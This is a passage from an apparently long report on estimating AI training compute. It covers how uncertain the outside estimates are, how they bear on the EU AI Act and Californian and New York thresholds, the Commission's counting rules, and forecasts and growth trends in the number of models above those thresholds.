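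2. Identify the method. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it puts at roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reasoned that Opus 4 is a larger model. It also thought Opus 4 could be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Nobody counted operations or chips for Opus 4 itself. As a rough guide, a count from published parameters and tokens is accurate within a factor of 2, an estimate from leaked hardware details within 3, and an estimate from test scores within 5.

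3. Count the independent sources. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has some support from both test scores and a remark about cost, but neither shows how much larger the Opus 4 run was. The comparison with other models adds little, because Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 differ by a factor of 7.

4. Check what the figure includes. Epoch AI's explanation doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which developers were rapidly increasing when Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025. Nor does it mention data written by other models. Including either could raise the total.

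5. Widen or narrow the range. Epoch AI's range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ has its logarithmic midpoint at 10²⁶, so the published 1.5 × 10²⁶ is towards the high end. Suppose the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure is accurate within a factor of 2, the assumed increase in scale within 3, and the allowance for reinforcement learning within 1.5. The square-root rule combines these into a factor of about 3.9.

The reader can then replace 1.5 × 10²⁶ with "about 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 4", which means 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶. This range is wider than Epoch AI's "probably" range, which has no stated probability, but much narrower than the database's definition of Speculative, which would allow values up to 4.7 × 10²⁷. To train with that much compute in 90 days, using 16-bit training at 40% utilization, Anthropic would have needed more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's entire capacity in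 December 2025.

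## What the ranges can support: thresholds, counts and trends

A range can be narrow enough to answer one question and too wide to answer another. If Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 4, the model is almost certainly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the same estimate gives only even odds that the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York.

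### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU. Because such capabilities are hard to define, the Act also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026.

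Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They also have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

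Two US states use a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and places similar duties on large developers.

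### What EU developers have to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it have to be in the total? |
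|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
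| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules settle some of the questions about GPT-5's total, at least for EU law. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate private training data for GPT-5, it would have to count the operations used to generate the data but not those used to train GPT-4.5.

Generating data can still add a lot. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of synthetic text and keeps one token in ten from a model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter:

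2 × 200 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 40% of the EU threshold. An outsider would miss it even if they knew the new model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on.

Developers can use either of the two counting methods from 2018. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training and does twice as many operations in the same time has to report twice as much compute.

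### A 30% margin for developers

The developer's estimate must be, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions and report the total to two significant figures. If it reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value should be between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't give a probability for this margin, so it isn't a 90% interval.

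The margin leaves doubt only about models close to the threshold. If the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be above or below 10²⁵.

A developer should be able to do this well because it has the training logs. But the guidelines don't define "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" in their hardware formula, so a developer could enter the share of time its chips were busy. This may have happened with the 85% reported for the first stage of training Thomson, which Thomson Reuters built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. If utilization was 18% in every stage, the reported total is 3.6 times too high, far outside a 30% margin.

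For Thomson, an error of that size could change who is legally responsible for the model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another developer's model can take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-397B on ten trillion tokens, a third of its compute is 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Thomson's reported 4.6 × 10²³ is above that threshold, but with 18% utilization in every stage it would be 1.3 × 10²³, well below it. Companies that can't estimate the original model's compute use fixed thresholds instead.

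### What an outsider's estimate can do

Outsiders' estimates are often accurate only within a factor of 3 to 31. The legal question is how much compute the developer used, and an outsider's range can't settle that when the developer has the logs.

However, regulators still have to rely on developers to report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK had no independent technical means of checking reported compute and could not confirm that developers had disclosed all relevant runs.

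Outside estimates are useful here because they can prompt a regulator to ask questions. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risks. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for an unreported model would be a good reason to ask for the logs, even if the estimate has a wide range.

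### The probability that a model is above a threshold

If the estimate has a log-normal distribution, the probability that a model exceeds a threshold T is

P(above T) = Φ( log₁₀(C / T) / s )

Here C is the central estimate, s is its standard deviation in powers of ten, and Φ is the bell-curve function from the comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For GPT-4, C is 2.1 × 10²⁵, so log₁₀(C / T) is 0.32 for the EU threshold. With a Confident rating, s is 0.29, so the threshold is 1.11 standard deviations below the central estimate, and the probability that GPT-4's training compute exceeded it is 87%.

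| Model and threshold | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) above 10²⁵ | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) above 10²⁶ | 99% | 86% | 77% |
| Inflection-2.5 (1.0 × 10²⁵) above 10²⁵ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4 is rated Speculative in the database, and taking that rating literally gives 64%. Using the factor of 2.7 from the leaked hardware details and the chance that the leak was wrong gives 89%. A better rating wouldn't help for Inflection-2.5, because its central estimate is exactly at the threshold.

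If the threshold is at the bottom of the estimate's 90% interval, the probability that the model exceeds it is 95%. An estimate therefore has to be at least 3 times the threshold to reach that probability if it is rated Confident, 10 times if Likely and 31 times if Speculative.

The choice of method can matter more than the width of the range. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a factor of 2.2, gives a 98% chance that the model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate from test scores, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a factor of 5, gives a 32% chance.

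These probabilities depend on the log-normal shape, especially when the threshold is well inside the range. Suppose a known cluster and run length give 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 16-bit training and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for 8-bit. A log-normal distribution centered on the logarithmic midpoint, just below 10²⁵, would put the chance of exceeding a 10²⁵ threshold slightly below half. But if there is an 80% chance that the developer used 8-bit numbers and the other inputs are well known, the chance of exceeding it is about 80%.

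Developers can also keep training runs just below a threshold. A company that wants to avoid the EU's duties could plan a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who correctly estimated 9 × 10²⁴, with an uncertainty of a factor of 3, would still give the model a 44% chance of being above the threshold. If many developers did this, outsiders would overestimate how many models the law covers.

### Counting models above a threshold

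Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. A count of 33 treats all the listed models as certainly above the threshold and the other 22 as certainly below it.

Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives a better estimate of the count. A model with an 87% chance adds 0.87 to the total, and one with a 30% chance adds 0.3. The sum is the expected number of models above the threshold, even if the errors are related. The table applies this to the 25 listed models that have a compute figure, assuming every estimate is equally accurate.

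| Threshold | Central estimates at or above it | Expected number, each within a factor of 3 | Expected number, each within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 | 21 | 18 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Counting models by their central estimates gives too high a number at 10²⁵ and too low a number at 10²⁶. All 25 central estimates are at or above the lower threshold, so correcting errors can only remove models from that count. At the higher threshold, corrections could remove only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, but could add any of the other 23 models.

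The expected 21 leaves out the other models on Epoch AI's lists. The eight without a compute figure add about 7 if each has a 90% chance of being above 10²⁵. The 22 uncertain models should each have less than a 50% chance. At 20% each, they would add about 4, bringing the total close to Epoch AI's 33. This agreement is partly luck, because the total would be 30 at 10% each and 37 at 40%.

The range around the total is harder to calculate than the total, because it depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, and every estimate is accurate within a factor of 3, the number of the 25 models above 10²⁵ should be 21, give or take about 3. But seven of the estimates come from test scores and probably share errors. If those seven models' training methods were six months ahead of the reference models', all seven estimates would be too high by a factor of 2.4, and correcting them would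 put Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo below 10²⁵.

Small training runs are also more common than large ones. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, about ten times as many as Epoch AI lists above 10²⁵. More models therefore fall just below a threshold than just above it, so random errors push more models up across the threshold than down.

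If the number of models roughly triples with each tenfold decrease in compute, random errors would inflate a count of central estimates above a threshold by about 6% for Confident estimates and 27% for Likely ones. Adding up each model's probability of exceeding the threshold corrects this only if the estimators have already allowed for very large runs being less likely than smaller ones.

Neither method includes models that nobody has listed. Epoch AI looked at recent releases from developers with enough hardware, models with high test scores, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. A large, low-scoring model from a little-known developer could be missing, as could any model a company used only internally. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, so the 33 is best read as an incomplete historical count.

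The list also differs from the set of models the law covers. Epoch AI includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, but the EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's first test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow set of tasks is still exempt.

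### Forecasts of the count

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, within the range of 103 to 306 given earlier. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the 90% interval is 45 to 148.

The forecast first projects the compute available for AI, using a growth rate of about 4.1x a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x, with three times as much weight on the lower one. The forecast then assigns 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. Finally, it divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

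In those years, each size group of models used about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the group one-tenth its size. Each model in the larger group also used ten times as much compute, so the two groups had roughly the same number of models. When the largest runs grow tenfold, another whole group therefore ends up above a fixed threshold, which is why the forecast adds more models each year than the year before.

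The EU could regulate fewer models than the forecast predicts, because some models may be available only outside the EU. It could also regulate more, because the forecast doesn't count models that other companies have substantially modified.

Epoch AI made a separate forecast for notable models, meaning those with high scores, many users, many citations, high training costs or historical importance. Its median forecast was that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement that counts will rise quickly is not independent confirmation.

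Errors in past estimates matter less to these forecasts than assumptions about future investment. If all of Epoch AI's compute figures were too low by a factor of 2 and compute grew 5x a year, models would reach each threshold about five months earlier than forecast. The gap between the conservative and aggressive scenarios is much larger.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A law could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This count is more stable than the count above a fixed threshold because the threshold rises as training runs grow.

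But all the uncertainty about the largest run would then affect the threshold. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. Six models on its list have central estimates at or above that. xAI's remarks suggest that Grok 4's pre-training used only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that were the total, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10²⁵ and the number of models would double to 12.

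Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the law applied to them, because that would depend on a competitor's secret figure. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures and publishing the threshold. With a fixed number, developers can check whether the law applies to them before they start training.

The EU can also change its compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Article 51 threshold was still 10²⁵ in July.

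### Why growth can be clearer than any single estimate

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. That interval is much narrower than the range for most individual models, because independent errors average out when a trend is fitted to many models.

For n models spread evenly over Y years, the standard error of the annual growth, in powers of ten, is approximately

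standard error ≈ s × √12 / (Y × √n)

Suppose there are 50 models over five years, all rated Likely, and the true growth rate is 5x a year. The standard error of the estimated growth rate, in log10 units, is 0.61 × 3.46 / (5 × 7.07) ≈ 0.06, so the 90% interval extends 1.645 times that, or 0.098, on either side of the estimate. The growth rate is therefore known within a factor of 1.25, although each model's compute is known only within a factor of 10.

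| Accuracy of each estimate | 90% interval for growth of 5x a year |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 4.5x to 5.6x |
| Within a factor of 10 | 4.0x to 6.3x |
| Within a factor of 31 | 3.6x to 7.0x |

The calculation includes only estimation errors. Real differences between training runs also scatter the points around the line and widen the interval.

A trend based on two models is far less reliable. Going from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025 implies growth of 3.9x a year. If the first figure is accurate within a factor of 2.7 and the second within 3, the 90% interval for this growth rate is 2.1x to 7.3x.

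Small differences in the growth rate also compound. Three more years of growth from Grok 4 would lead to a run of 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 4x a year, or 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 6x, more than three times as much.

### When the errors have a direction

If every estimate is off by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. For example, if all the estimates were too low by a factor of 3, the trend line on a log plot would be too low but just as steep. The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes over time.

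Suppose the estimates are correct at the start of a five-year period but drift steadily until they are too low by a factor of 3 at the end. The error then grows by a factor of 3^(1/5), or about 1.25, each year, so true growth of 5x a year would appear as 5 / 1.25 = 4x. If the error reached a factor of 3 in two years instead, growth would appear as 2.9x a year. Adding more models with the same drift would narrow the interval calculated from the scatter, but the interval would still be centered on the wrong value.

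A drift of this size is plausible. If an estimator still assumed 16-bit training after developers had moved to 8-bit numbers, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 1.75. If the estimator also ignored reinforcement learning, and its compute had grown to 70% of pre-training compute, the estimate would be too low by another factor of 1.7, or about 3 in total.

Estimates can also drift upwards. Estimates based on test scores are too high for models with better training methods, so growth would look too fast if estimators relied more and more on scores. If estimates went from accurate to three times too high over five years, true growth of 5x a year would appear as 6.2x.

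Choosing only the largest models adds an upward bias, because a model is more likely to look like the largest if its estimate is too high. Suppose five developers each train a model with the same compute. The highest of five Confident estimates will typically be about 2.2 times the true value, and the highest of five Likely estimates about 5 times. If estimates for leading models went from Confident to Likely over five years as developers disclosed less, this effect alone would make 5x annual growth look like almost 6x.

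These biases could partly cancel, but nobody can check that without the developers' figures. The 4x to 6x interval is therefore better evidence about random error than about gradual changes in the quality of the estimates.

### Missing closed models

Of the 70 notable base models from 2023 in Epoch AI's data, only 44 had a compute figure. Missing figures don't distort the growth rate if the models without them are similar to the rest. But the leading closed developers disclose the least and probably train the largest models. If their models disappear from the data while smaller open ones remain, the trend will look flatter than it is.

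The lack of estimates for 2026 could make growth look much slower than it is. If we assumed that no model larger than Grok 4 had been trained by September 2026, we would calculate growth of 2.5x a year since GPT-4, compared with 3.9x a year between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4. The drop would come entirely from treating missing data as evidence of no growth. The trend should therefore end at the last date for which the data are reasonably complete.

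### Is compute still a good proxy for capability?

Even if regulators knew every model's training compute exactly, they would still need to decide whether it was a good guide to risk. A common objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a weaker guide. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers now get more of a model's capability after training. They can have the model reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work as an agent with tools and memory.

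OpenAI's o1-mini, an early example, scored far higher than Llama 3.1 405B on difficult mathematics problems, although Epoch AI thinks it probably took much less compute to train. Measuring either model's training compute more precisely would not change this.

Developers may also be able to reach high performance by improving an existing model. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run for Thomson, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, cost less than $450,000. They report that Thomson averaged 78.5% across their tests, compared with 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the compute used to train Qwen3.5-397B is included, Thomson would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP only if Alibaba had trained that model on about 94 trillion tokens or more.

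Thomson is weaker evidence than these averages suggest. Chen and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and half of the averaged tests cover law or tax, where Thomson Reuters wanted the model to do well. Thomson scored 39.9% on coding, compared with 57.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The base model already averaged 73.0%, so most of Thomson's performance came from training that Alibaba had paid for.

Ansari also describes four ways a developer could stay below a threshold and still build a very capable model: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. The Commission's counting rules cover much of the first three, because developers have to include the compute used to train any weights they reuse. The fourth adds nothing to training compute, so rules for counting training compute can't cover it.

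Defenders of compute thresholds usually present them as a first filter. Training compute is a single number that developers can estimate before a run starts, before there is a finished model to test. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable approach for now. Developers can contest the classification of a harmless model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it because of the model's capabilities or impact. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first filter but argues that regulators also need rules for how companies run models after training.

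This is a reasonable defence, but it works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Someone has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold, because its developer doesn't have to report it, and better training methods make such models more common. Ho and colleagues estimated, with great uncertainty, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later, far below the threshold even if the developer's figure is off by 30%.

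*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware. Raising the threshold to that level would leave regulators with fewer models to examine, and only two of the 25 central estimates on Epoch AI's list would exceed it. But it would also exempt more models that reach high capability with less compute, so regulators would depend more on capability tests to find them.
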